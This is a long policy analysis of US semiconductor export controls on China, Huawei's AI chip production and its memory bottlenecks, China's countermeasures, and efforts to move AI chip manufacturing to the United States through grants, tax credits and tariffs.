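Boston Consulting Group had predicted much larger losses in March 2020, in *How Restrictions to Trade with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors*. It estimated that over the following three to five years, American chip companies would lose 8 percentage points of world market share and 16 percent of their revenue if the United States kept its existing restrictions, and 18 points and 37 percent if it banned all chip sales to Chinese customers. The firm expected lower revenue to force companies to cut research, which would make their products less competitive and lose them customers outside China too, reducing revenue further.

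The United States never imposed a complete ban, so nobody can test the second forecast. But it kept the earlier restrictions and added much stricter ones, so the first forecast is a reasonable minimum. Instead of losing market share, American companies went from 47 percent of the world market in 2019 to about half in 2024, by the Semiconductor Industry Association's count, and their sales rose from about $193 billion to about $318 billion.

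Boston Consulting Group could not have foreseen how much the world would soon spend on AI, and without that spending its forecast might have looked better. American companies might also have grown faster with free access to China. And because much of the growth came from Nvidia, the total can hide losses elsewhere, like those in the New York Fed study. But the figures do rule out the downward spiral, at least for the industry as a whole.

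### Putting American buyers first

If the main economic objection to selling chips to China is that it takes them from American buyers, Congress could deal with that directly. The GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks introduced in 2025, would have required companies to offer advanced AI chips to customers in the United States before exporting them to China. The Senate put the proposal in its version of the annual defence bill that October, but Congress left it out of the final law. Nvidia opposed the proposal, saying that the company did not deprive American customers in order to serve foreign ones.

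The proposal is attractive because it would adjust to the market. In a shortage, American customers would buy the chips and few would go to China. In a glut, American customers would decline them, and Nvidia could sell them to China instead of leaving capacity idle. Huang's principle that America should get the most advanced chips first is similar, but Nvidia would decide how to apply it.

Whether the law worked would depend on its details. An American company might refuse an H200 because it is waiting for a newer chip, and then find that H200 production has used up the capacity needed to make the newer one. A useful test would have to cover everything that competes for the same fabrication, memory and packaging. The law would also have to settle the price at which sellers offer chips to American buyers, or sellers could comply by asking for more than any American buyer would pay.

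ITIF proposes a simpler rule, under which American companies would wait a fixed period after releasing a chip, such as 6 or 12 months, before accepting Chinese orders. Military-linked buyers and others on government lists would remain banned, and Nvidia would no longer need to design special chips for China. A waiting period is easy to enforce, but its length doesn't depend on how long the shortage lasts. The rule would also be much looser than current policy, since a 12-month wait would already have let Nvidia sell its first Blackwell data-centre chips in China.

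The Trump administration chose a policy between these proposals when it allowed H200 sales. ABC News reports that one condition was an adequate supply in the United States. None of these rules addresses the security objection to selling the chips. A right of first refusal would protect American buyers from a shortage, but once they had all the chips they wanted, the rest could still go to China.

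### Would a rival make the sale?

China has few foreign alternatives to Nvidia's AI chips. Nvidia's closest competitor, AMD, is also American, and the foreign direct product rule can stop companies in other countries from selling China replacements. The most likely replacement is a Chinese chip, usually from Huawei.

ITIF treated Huawei as a serious competitor, reporting in 2025 that analysts expected its Ascend 910C to match Nvidia's H100 at 60 to 70 percent of the cost. Nvidia had released the H100 in 2022, so even this optimistic comparison put Huawei about three years behind. Huawei also has to get enough chips made to replace American ones. It can take some of the sales that Nvidia gives up, but the performance and supply of its chips still limit how many.

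Chipmaking equipment is different because strong foreign suppliers already exist. Direct American exports of this equipment to China fell by about two-thirds, from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $2.3 billion in 2025, while China's total imports of it rose.

The American figure counts only direct exports. American equipment makers also have factories in other countries, such as Singapore, and the figure leaves out any machines they ship to China from there. The companies' sales to China may therefore have fallen much less than American exports did, or even risen. The total for Chinese imports includes both ordinary and advanced machines, so it does not show that China replaced the particular tools the United States was trying to withhold.

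The New York Fed study offers firmer evidence that foreign suppliers gained. After BIS listed a Chinese company, the company's non-US suppliers earned more revenue, especially those in US-allied countries. Crosignani and colleagues give the example of ASML, which was able to sell more lithography machines to Chinese companies for several years before the Dutch government restricted those sales.

ITIF and the CSIS paper argue that export controls on chipmaking equipment are the most likely to work, even though rivals can most easily replace American sales of equipment. Manufacturers make chips by the million, and smugglers can hide them easily. Chipmaking machines are heavy, come in small numbers and need specialists to install and maintain them. Withholding them also limits a factory's entire output. As ITIF puts it, "It's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish." Secretary of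 State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that controls on equipment were crucial to keeping America's lead, according to ABC News.

Such controls work only if the Netherlands and Japan apply rules as strict as the American ones. A bill in Congress, H.R. 8170 in the House and S. 4281 in the Senate, would press allies to align their controls. The United States has some leverage because many foreign machines contain American parts or technology, so the foreign direct product rule can cover them. But using that leverage against allies gives foreign manufacturers a reason to design American parts out of their machines.

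Closer alignment would stop competitors from picking up the orders that American equipment makers have to refuse, but it would not bring those orders back. Factory subsidies could replace some of them, because every new fab in the United States has to buy machines. Crosignani and colleagues recommend that governments combine export controls with measures that increase domestic demand for the restricted products, and they consider the CHIPS Act consistent with that aim.

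## How has China responded, and would selling it more chips slow its own industry?

Supporters of market access predict that Chinese customers will stay dependent on American companies that sell to them, and that if Washington blocks those sales, the customers will buy from Huawei instead and fund its efforts to catch up. This assumes that Huawei can make more chips when it gets more orders, and that Beijing will let Chinese companies buy American ones. In 2026 there was good reason to doubt both.

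### From orders to better chips

The prediction depends on a chain of causes:

1. Export controls keep Nvidia out, so Chinese companies have to order from Huawei and its domestic rivals.
2. The orders bring in revenue, which pays for research and new production lines.
3. Factories that make more chips learn how to make them with fewer defects, and programmers who use the chips find the faults in their software.
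4. The chips improve and win more customers.

Some evidence supports the first two steps. *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Huawei earned $7.5 billion from AI chips in 2025 and expects about $12 billion in 2026, based on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others.

The third step is clearest in chipmaking equipment. A former employee of Naura, China's largest equipment maker, told Reuters that SMIC and other Chinese fabs used to prefer American machines and "would not really give Chinese firms a chance". That changed in 2023, when tighter American controls left the fabs no choice. Naura has since supplied etching tools, which carve circuit patterns into the wafer, for 14-nanometre production, and by December 2025 it was testing them on one of SMIC's 7-nanometre lines (Daily Sabah's *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule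 for chipmakers* (2025)).

Huawei's software still lags behind Nvidia's. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete the training even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei's software to improve as more Chinese developers use it and report bugs. Those developers still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

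### A policy that began in 2014

Opponents of chip sales reply that China would be building its own industry anyway. In 2014, the Chinese government published a national plan for chips and set up a state investment fund, known as the Big Fund. American AI chips were freely on sale in China until 2022. The fund's third phase, which began in 2024, has 344 billion yuan ($49 billion), more than the $39 billion that the CHIPS Act provides for factory subsidies.

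Beijing also influences what chipmakers buy. In 2025 officials began telling companies seeking to build or expand a fab that at least half of the equipment had to be Chinese. The government has not published the rule, but three people familiar with it told Reuters that officials usually reject applications that fall short. Officials relax the requirement for advanced production lines, where Chinese machines are not yet good enough. One of the three people said the eventual aim was 100 percent. American, Japanese and European companies can therefore lose orders even for machines that their own governments allow them to sell.

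This history shows that Beijing wanted a domestic industry whether or not American chips were available, but the controls probably still sped up Chinese equipment development. The state had encouraged SMIC to use Chinese machines for nine years, and according to the former Naura employee, SMIC mostly avoided them until it lost access to American ones. Lifting the controls would not necessarily slow that development, because the 50 percent rule now guarantees Naura the customers it once gained because of the controls.

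### How many chips Huawei makes

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. The lowest came from the US Commerce Department, which said in June 2025 that all Chinese companies together would make 200,000 AI chips that year. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected 200,000 to 300,000 from Huawei alone. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, people familiar with Huawei's plans told Bloomberg that the company would make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure.

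| Source of the estimate | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department (all Chinese makers) | 200,000 | – |
| SemiAnalysis | 200,000–300,000 | – |
| Bloomberg's sources (910C only) | about 300,000 | 600,000 |
| Council on Foreign Relations, main case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| Council on Foreign Relations, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

In December 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations considered its high estimate of Huawei's 2025 AI chip production very aggressive, but Epoch AI later arrived at the same figure. Epoch's estimate is high partly because it counts the older 910B as well as the 910C. Much of the 2025 production also relied on foreign parts, including processor dies that Huawei had obtained from TSMC through a shell company.

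Other Chinese companies make AI chips too. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* puts deliveries by all Chinese makers at 1.65 million.

Huawei's chips are also much weaker than Nvidia's. The Ascend 950, Huawei's main chip for 2026, does about half as many 8-bit calculations per second as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Epoch therefore converts both companies' output into the equivalent number of H100s. Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 5.9 million equal 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4 percent as much computing power. The Council's two cases for 2026 give under 3 percent and about 4 percent. The analysts disagree about how many chips Huawei makes but agree that it is far behind Nvidia.

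Huawei is more competitive at running models than at training them. Nvidia's B300 does 6.75 times as many 4-bit calculations per second as the Ascend 950, but it moves only twice as much data per second through its memory as the 950DT, the better of the Ascend 950's two versions. Epoch assumes that the 950DT costs about $20,000 and the B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the two offer the same memory speed per dollar.

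Huawei has also sped up its plans. Its Ascend 960DT should be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than first announced, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The Council had expected the Ascend 960 to be Huawei's first chip to surpass the H200. If Huawei keeps to the new date and can make the chip in quantity, selling the H200 will soon do less to keep Chinese customers dependent.

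### Which shortage limits Huawei?

Huawei could run short of logic dies or memory. SMIC makes the dies with older lithography tools, because export controls deny it the most advanced ones. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC's capacity for chips at 7 nanometres and below was 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It calculates that Huawei could get millions of dies a month from 20,000 wafers, and concludes that SMIC is no longer the bottleneck.

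TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) is less optimistic about Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, because competition for SMIC's capacity could sharply limit the company's plan to triple its output. Both assessments may be right if Huawei gets most of the capacity and leaves little for its rivals.

SMIC also loses many dies to defects. The share that work, called the yield, falls quickly as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a flaw:

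**Yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × die area)**

Epoch illustrates this with a phone chip of 137 square millimetres and an assumed yield of 70 percent. Huawei's 910C used two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 uses two of about 400. At the defect rate in Epoch's example, the yield would be 18 percent for the larger die and 35 percent for the smaller. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so each wafer would produce more than three times as many working dies. This probably explains why Huawei released a new chip with less processing power than the old one.

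Ascend chips are also slow to make. JP Morgan estimates that each one takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished processor, compared with about three for similar chips at TSMC, according to The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market*.

HBM is the tighter limit for now. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in late 2024, before American controls on it took effect. A 910C needs eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips, and Epoch expects it to run out in 2026. Huawei switched half of its planned 2026 chips to a slower kind of memory. Of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch's estimate, only about 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM.

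Even that number may be too high, because no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November 2026 (Downing, 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*). SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

Epoch divides Nvidia's lead over Huawei into two parts, counting only the chips that Huawei could make with Chinese HBM:

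**Lead in computing power = lead in usable HBM × lead in computing power per gigabyte of HBM**

| Year | Lead in usable HBM | Lead per gigabyte | Total lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | about 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | about 100 times |

In 2026 the memory shortage accounts for most of the gap. By 2028 CXMT's expansion should have eased the shortage, and Huawei's weaker processors, which are largely a result of SMIC's older tools, will matter almost as much. Epoch's forecasts for 2028 are uncertain, partly because Nvidia has not settled how much memory its own chips will have.

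### Controls on chips, memory and machines

A ban on finished AI chips limits what Chinese AI companies can buy, but it also pushes them to buy from Huawei. A ban on HBM limits how many chips Huawei can sell them, and a ban on advanced lithography tools limits how good those chips can be. The boost to China's chip industry that advocates of sales worry about therefore comes mainly from the ban on finished chips, while the other controls keep Huawei from taking full advantage of it. If Washington allowed sales of chipmaking equipment to China but not of chips, Huawei would have both the customers and the means to supply them.

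Controls on inputs take longer to work. Fabs keep using the machines they already have, and China's stockpile delayed the effect of the HBM controls by well over a year.

Export controls also push Chinese companies to find other methods. Because Huawei cannot get SMIC to print much smaller circuits, it plans to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The controls do not cover most of the machines that bond the dies, and China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch company that makes them, rose from 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter. Huawei does not plan to use the technique in an Ascend chip until 2030, and Epoch expects Nvidia to stack more advanced dies two years earlier.

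### Would American chips take Huawei's customers?

When Huawei cannot meet demand, an Nvidia chip sold in China does not have to cost it a sale:

**Huawei's sales = the smaller of what it can make and what Chinese buyers still want after imports**

Epoch estimates that Huawei can make 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. If Chinese companies wanted 3 million, Huawei could sell everything it made and 2.12 million of that demand would remain unmet. Imports would reduce Huawei's sales only above 2.12 million, so importing 600,000 would not affect them.

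The demand figure here is invented, and the calculation leaves out other Chinese makers, but it shows why the quantity matters. Modest sales would give Chinese AI companies more computing power without taking orders from Huawei, while very large sales could take those orders but would give China far more computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could make for itself in a year until 2028 or 2029.

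Imports could still hurt Huawei by holding down its prices, even before they reduced its sales. Chinese makers raised the prices of new AI chips by up to 50 percent in two months as memory became more expensive, according to CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026). If more Nvidia chips were available, Huawei would find it harder to pass such costs on to customers and would have less to spend on research.

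Selling chips to China could also slow its industry through software. If the best Chinese developers train their models on Nvidia chips, Huawei loses the customers who would learn most about its software's faults. This is the strongest part of the case for selling, because it holds even if Huawei sells every chip it makes. But the United States would have to accept an immediate increase in Chinese computing power to get a slower rival later, and it would need Beijing to cooperate.

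### The chips waiting in Hong Kong

Beijing has not cooperated so far. In July 2025, after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H20 again, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoors", hidden features that could let someone track a chip or switch it off remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. Officials later discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20.

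The Council on Foreign Relations called the refusal "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips, since China needed all the computing power it could get. Washington offered a better chip, the H200, in December 2025, but Beijing restricted that one too, which suggests it also wanted to protect its own industry.

By May 2026 the United States had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told several of them that they could buy limited numbers for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and should favour Chinese chips for running the models. The first deliveries came in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. The United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import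 licenses*.

About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by early November, two people told Reuters, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each (AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026)). Each H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so the waiting chips equal about two-thirds of Epoch's estimate for Huawei's 2026 output. Chinese companies clearly wanted the chips, since a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier.

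The same companies have ordered the RTX Pro 5500, a less powerful Nvidia workstation chip that American rules allow in China. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million at about $11,400 each, and total Chinese orders passed 6 million, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). One source said Nvidia could make at most 3 million for the whole world in 2027, and another said it had told partners to expect only 5 to 10 percent of what they asked for. A later report, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order*, lowers that figure to 1 percent. Buyers who expect to receive a fraction of their order have a reason to ask for more than they need, so the totals probably overstate demand.

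The orders are still a sign of how short of chips these companies are. In 2025 they rejected a similar Nvidia product, the RTX 6000D, because it cost too much for what it could do. Kwon (2026) reports in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* that commercial shipments of the new chip should begin in early 2027 and that the companies plan to use it mainly for running models. Beijing reportedly wants Chinese chips to do that work, so the interests of China's AI companies and its chipmakers conflict.

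An American licence to sell chips to China does not guarantee a Chinese buyer. Beijing can let in enough Nvidia chips to help its AI companies train models and reserve the rest of the market for Huawei. China would then gain computing power while developing little of the dependence on American chips that supporters use to justify the sales.

Supporters of the limits also have little reason to be reassured by the waiting chips, because Beijing could let them in whenever it decided that its AI companies needed them more than Huawei needed protection. Beijing's refusal to admit them weakens the claim that American controls caused Nvidia to lose its Chinese sales, at least since Washington began granting licences.

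### Rare earths and the truce

China has also restricted its own exports. In December 2024, a day after the United States announced its controls on HBM, China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond to the United States. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, lasers and coatings. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

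The dispute grew that autumn. At the end of September, BIS published the affiliates rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any business at least half owned by listed companies. In October, China announced controls on five more rare earths and claimed authority over foreign products that contained Chinese rare earths. The United States had claimed similar authority over foreign products for years under its foreign direct product rule.

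Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed to a truce, and in November 2025 each government suspended some of its rules for a year. In November 2026, while negotiating a broader trade deal, both governments extended the main suspensions by only two months. The dates below come from Global Rift, People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

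| Measure | Announced | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China's ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| China's licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| China's ban on supplying 16 American organisations with goods that have military uses | April 2025 | Suspended until January 2027; exporters must apply for licences |
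| The US affiliates rule | September 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's controls on five more rare earths and on foreign goods containing Chinese ones | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

China also still bans supplying the American military with such goods, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The truce leaves a gap in American export controls too. While the affiliates rule is suspended, a company on the Entity List can still buy through subsidiaries that BIS has not listed.

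Retaliation can make American fabs more expensive because chipmaking uses many of these materials. Some chips contain gallium or germanium. Yttrium, one of the seven rare earths that still need a licence, goes into coatings that protect the inside of etching machines. Precision motors use strong rare earth magnets. But a fab uses small quantities of most of these materials, so even a steep price rise would add little to the cost of a wafer.

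A missing part could cost much more if it halted production. The imaginary fab in the earlier example, with fixed costs of $4 billion a year, would lose about $77 million for every week it stood idle. Fab owners can protect themselves by holding larger stocks or paying suppliers outside China to expand, but both cost money, and a truce that governments renew two months at a time is little help to a company planning a factory for 2030. If these costs rise, a fixed subsidy pays for less capacity. A fab in Arizona protects the United States against the loss of Taiwan's factories, but it can still depend on materials from China.

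## How much AI chip production has moved to the United States?

By December 2026, factories in the United States could make the logic die of an AI chip, but most of the work to turn it into a finished product still took place in Asia. TSMC's first fab in Phoenix, Arizona, has made chips in high volume since late 2024 using N4, a 4-nanometre process similar to the one that produces the H200 in Taiwan. Its yields are comparable to those of TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. Nvidia and TSMC produced their first American wafer of Blackwell chips there in October 2025.

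Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forecasts that American-made chips will meet half of domestic demand, up from under 2 percent when President Trump took office, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Says U.S. Chip Output Will Cover Half of Domestic Demand* (2026). The starting figure looks too low for all chips, since American fabs had about a tenth of the world's capacity in 2022, so Lutnick may have meant only the most advanced ones.

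### One fab running, twelve plants promised

TSMC's planned investment in Arizona has grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion. That total covers 12 fabs and packaging plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). One of the 12 is making chips. The table draws on TSMC's statements, GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) and Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). N2, A16 and A14 are the generations that follow N3, in that order.

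| TSMC plant in Arizona | Technology | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First fab | N4 | In high-volume production |
| Second fab | N3 | Building complete; production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab | N2 and A16 | Machines due in September 2027; production due by 2030 |
| Fourth fab | – | Early construction |
| Fifth fab | – | Construction began on 4 December 2026; no production date |
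| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction |
| Sixth fab and second packaging plant | – | Planned |
| At least four more plants | 2 nanometres and below, and packaging | Announced in July 2026 without a firm schedule |

TSMC finished the building for its second Arizona fab in 2025 but was still installing machines in October 2026. Once the machines are installed, a company can need up to a year to test its production lines and increase output, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install* (2025).

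TSMC and the White House disagree about how much the company has promised to invest. At the ceremony for the fifth fab, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, spoke of an additional $100 billion, and Trump put the new total at $365 billion. TSMC then said it had already announced that $100 billion in July and its total was still $265 billion. The White House stood by the higher number, according to *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (Coglianese, 2026).

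TSMC will take a long time to spend either sum. Its budget for new plants and machines worldwide in 2026 is $60 billion to $64 billion. If a third of that went to Arizona every year, $265 billion would last about 13 years, although analysts expect the budget to grow. In October, TSMC said it would build 13 plants in Taiwan over the next several years and five or six abroad, according to Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026). One of the plants abroad is in Japan, so the plan seems to include at most about half of Arizona's eleven unfinished plants. When analysts asked Wei for a timetable in July, he said the schedule would depend on the market.

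Arizona also gets each technology years after Taiwan. TSMC began making N3 chips in volume in Taiwan in late 2022, almost five years before it plans to do so in Arizona. It started N2 production in Taiwan in late 2025. Nvidia designed Rubin, its AI chip generation after Blackwell, for a 3-nanometre process, so TSMC cannot make Rubin's logic dies in Arizona until the second fab opens.

### The other four companies

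TSMC is the only company making Nvidia's logic dies in the United States, but four others have large projects with public support.

| Company | What runs now | What comes next | CHIPS Act grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | N4 chips in Arizona | See above | $6.6 billion |
| Intel | Laptop and server processors on 18A, its most advanced process, in Arizona; advanced packaging in New Mexico | First Ohio fab, which Intel has postponed to 2030 or 2031 | Up to $7.9 billion, part of which the government later exchanged for shares |
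| Samsung | Older kinds of chips in Austin, Texas | 2-nanometre fab in Taylor, Texas | $4.7 billion |
| Micron | Memory chips in Virginia | Memory fabs in Idaho, with first wafers due in mid-2027, and New York, due around 2030 | Up to $6.4 billion |
| SK Hynix | Nothing yet | HBM packaging plant in Indiana, due in the second half of 2029 | $458 million |

In July 2025, Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for AI chips that Samsung will make at its Taylor fab. Intel's Arizona fab uses a more advanced process than TSMC's, but so far it has mostly made Intel's own processors.

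Some announced plants are never built. Solidigm, a subsidiary of SK Hynix, had planned to spend about $45 billion on two New York factories for NAND flash, the memory that stores data when the power is off. The project would have been far larger than SK Hynix's in Indiana. Solidigm dropped it after struggling to get American approval to ship equipment to its existing factory in Dalian, China, according to Lee (2026), in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*. If the export dispute was the reason, export controls directly undermined the effort to bring chip production to the United States. The timing alone does not prove this, since companies cancel projects for many reasons, but the case deserves more attention than general warnings about lost scale.

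### What happens to a die made in Phoenix

A logic die made in Phoenix still has to be combined with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is made from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Lee reports an American government finding that Korean companies have more than 70 percent of the world DRAM market. Micron, the main American maker, also produces its HBM in Asia.

Most dies then need advanced packaging in Taiwan. TSMC is expanding this work in Chiayi county, which is becoming one of the world's largest packaging bases (Qin and Yang, 2026, *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*). The finished chips return to American data centres inside servers. In the first half of 2026, the United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units, the category that includes AI servers (Hsiao, 2026, *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*).

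| Step | Main location in late 2026 | American plants |
|---|---|---|
| Logic die | Taiwan, with some N4 production in Arizona | N3 in Arizona from the third quarter of 2027 |
| Memory dies for HBM | South Korea, Japan and Taiwan | Micron's Idaho fab will make DRAM from mid-2027 |
| Stacking the HBM | South Korea and Taiwan | SK Hynix in Indiana from the second half of 2029 |
| Joining die and memory | Taiwan | Intel in New Mexico now; Amkor in Arizona from early 2028; TSMC in Arizona later |

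Amkor is an American packaging company that has agreed to work with TSMC. TSMC started building its own packaging plant in 2026 but gave no opening date in its December announcement. SK Hynix's plant will only partly reduce dependence on Korea, because the company has no American fab to make the memory dies the plant will stack.

The number of finished chips depends on the scarcest step:

**Finished AI chips = the smallest of the supplies of logic dies, HBM and packaging**

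Suppose TSMC can package 100,000 AI chips a month and its Taiwanese fabs already supply 100,000 dies. Another 20,000 dies from Arizona would not increase the output of finished chips until packaging capacity grew. TSMC's actual situation is similar. Wei said in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), "Our packaging capacity is so tight that now it limits my customers' growth."

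Relying on Taiwan for packaging weakens the protection that Congress wanted from the subsidies. If a blockade cut off Taiwan in 2027, the Phoenix fab could go on making AI dies, but it would have few places to send them for packaging. Intel's New Mexico plant is the likeliest substitute, and Wei told analysts that he would welcome more packaging by competitors because it would let TSMC sell more wafers. But a customer has to design a chip for a particular packaging method, so it could not switch in the middle of a crisis. For AI chips, spending a few billion dollars on packaging may therefore improve security more over the next few years than building another fab.

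### Grants and the tax credit

A CHIPS Act grant is a fixed sum that the government pays as a company reaches agreed construction and production milestones. TSMC's $6.6 billion grant was about 10 percent of the $65 billion it planned to spend in Arizona when it won the award, but is only 2.5 percent of $265 billion.

Congress set the tax credit at 25 percent of what a company spends on chip factories, and in July 2025 raised it to 35 percent for property that enters service after 2025. The credit covers buildings and machines, including those for packaging, but not land or offices. A company whose tax bill is smaller than the credit can take the difference in cash.

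Suppose the imaginary fab from the earlier example, which can process 400,000 wafers a year, costs $20 billion to build, and $19 billion of that qualifies for the credit. The owner spreads the $20 billion over five years, which gives the example's fixed costs of $4 billion a year.

| | No credit | 25% credit | 35% credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | – | $4.75 billion | $6.65 billion |
| Cost to the owner | $20 billion | $15.25 billion | $13.35 billion |
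| Fixed cost a year | $4 billion | $3.05 billion | $2.67 billion |
| Fixed cost per wafer when full | $10,000 | $7,625 | $6,675 |

With the 35 percent credit, the fab could run at two-thirds of capacity and have the same fixed cost per wafer as a full, unsubsidised fab. The credit can therefore make up for a large loss of customers, in China or anywhere else. The real saving is a little smaller because the owner cannot also deduct the credited $6.65 billion from its taxable income, which adds about $1.4 billion to its taxes over time at the 21 percent corporate rate. The owner also has to finance the machines before it receives the credit.

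The credit has no overall limit. If $100 billion of TSMC's spending in Arizona qualified at the higher rate of 35 percent, the government would give up $35 billion, nearly as much as the entire $39 billion grant fund. Some of that would reward decisions TSMC had already made. TSMC had almost finished the building for its second fab when Congress raised the rate, and the machines it is now installing there should qualify for the full 35 percent.

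The 2025 law, as Congress wrote it, required companies to begin construction by the end of 2026 to qualify. This gave them a strong reason to start work even on fabs they would not need for years. TSMC broke ground on its fifth fab less than four weeks before the deadline.

### Tariffs, and credits for companies that build

Grants and tax credits make chips cheaper to produce in the United States, and tariffs make imported chips more expensive. If a chip costs 10 percent more to make in Arizona than in Taiwan, a 25 percent duty on the Taiwanese chip makes the American one cheaper.

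The first phase of the Section 232 action, which took effect on 15 January 2026, has provided little of this incentive. It put a 25 percent duty on a narrow range of advanced logic chips and products containing them. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) lists seven exceptions, including one for American data centres, which buy most of these chips. The duty still applies to chips that pass through the United States on their way to China.

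A Commerce Department review that could end the data-centre exception was due on 1 July but had not appeared by late August. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimated that ending the exception would cost the American economy $90 billion a year. The group's members would pay much of the duty, so it has an interest in a high estimate, but the figure is plausible because a 25 percent duty on imports at their early 2026 rate would come to about $72 billion a year, before counting any wider effects. American AI companies would have to pay the duty for years before domestic plants could replace the imports.

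When the White House announced the first phase, it said that a second phase of wider chip tariffs might follow trade negotiations, together with a "tariff offset" programme for companies that invest in American production, according to iNews24's *美 상무장관 "미국서 만들면 관세 없다"* (2026). In September, Lutnick promised a "targeted" policy under which companies that produce in the United States would pay no tariffs and others should expect them (The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026)). He did not give a rate, starting date or list of products. In early December the administration was still threatening Samsung and SK Hynix with higher tariffs unless they expanded in the United States, according to Lee.

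The trade agreement with Taiwan contains the clearest example of such an offset. Under terms announced in January 2026, a Taiwanese company building a chip factory in the United States can import up to 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity without paying Section 232 duties during an approved construction period. Once the factory is complete, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its capacity. A company building a factory for 100,000 wafers a year could import the equivalent of up to 250,000 wafers a year without these duties during that period, and up to 150,000 a year after completion.

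This makes a planned fab valuable before it has produced anything, so the government has to check that companies are building what they promise. Without the approved construction period, a company could keep the larger allowance by never finishing the fab.

Taiwan also promised $250 billion of direct investment by its companies and another $250 billion in credit guarantees to support further investment. These sums probably overlap with TSMC's $265 billion, so adding them would exaggerate the total. The Commerce Department attributes TSMC's latest $100 billion to the agreement, while Wei told investors it was a response to demand from American customers. Both could have contributed, since the tariff allowance is worth most to a company with many chips to import.

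### How much more does an American chip cost?

Estimates of the cost gap vary widely because they measure different things. Boston Consulting Group calculated in 2020 that building and running an advanced fab for ten years cost about 30 percent more in the United States than in Taiwan or South Korea. It attributed 40 to 70 percent of the gap to more generous subsidies in Asia. Without the difference in subsidies, the American fab would have cost about 9 to 18 percent more.

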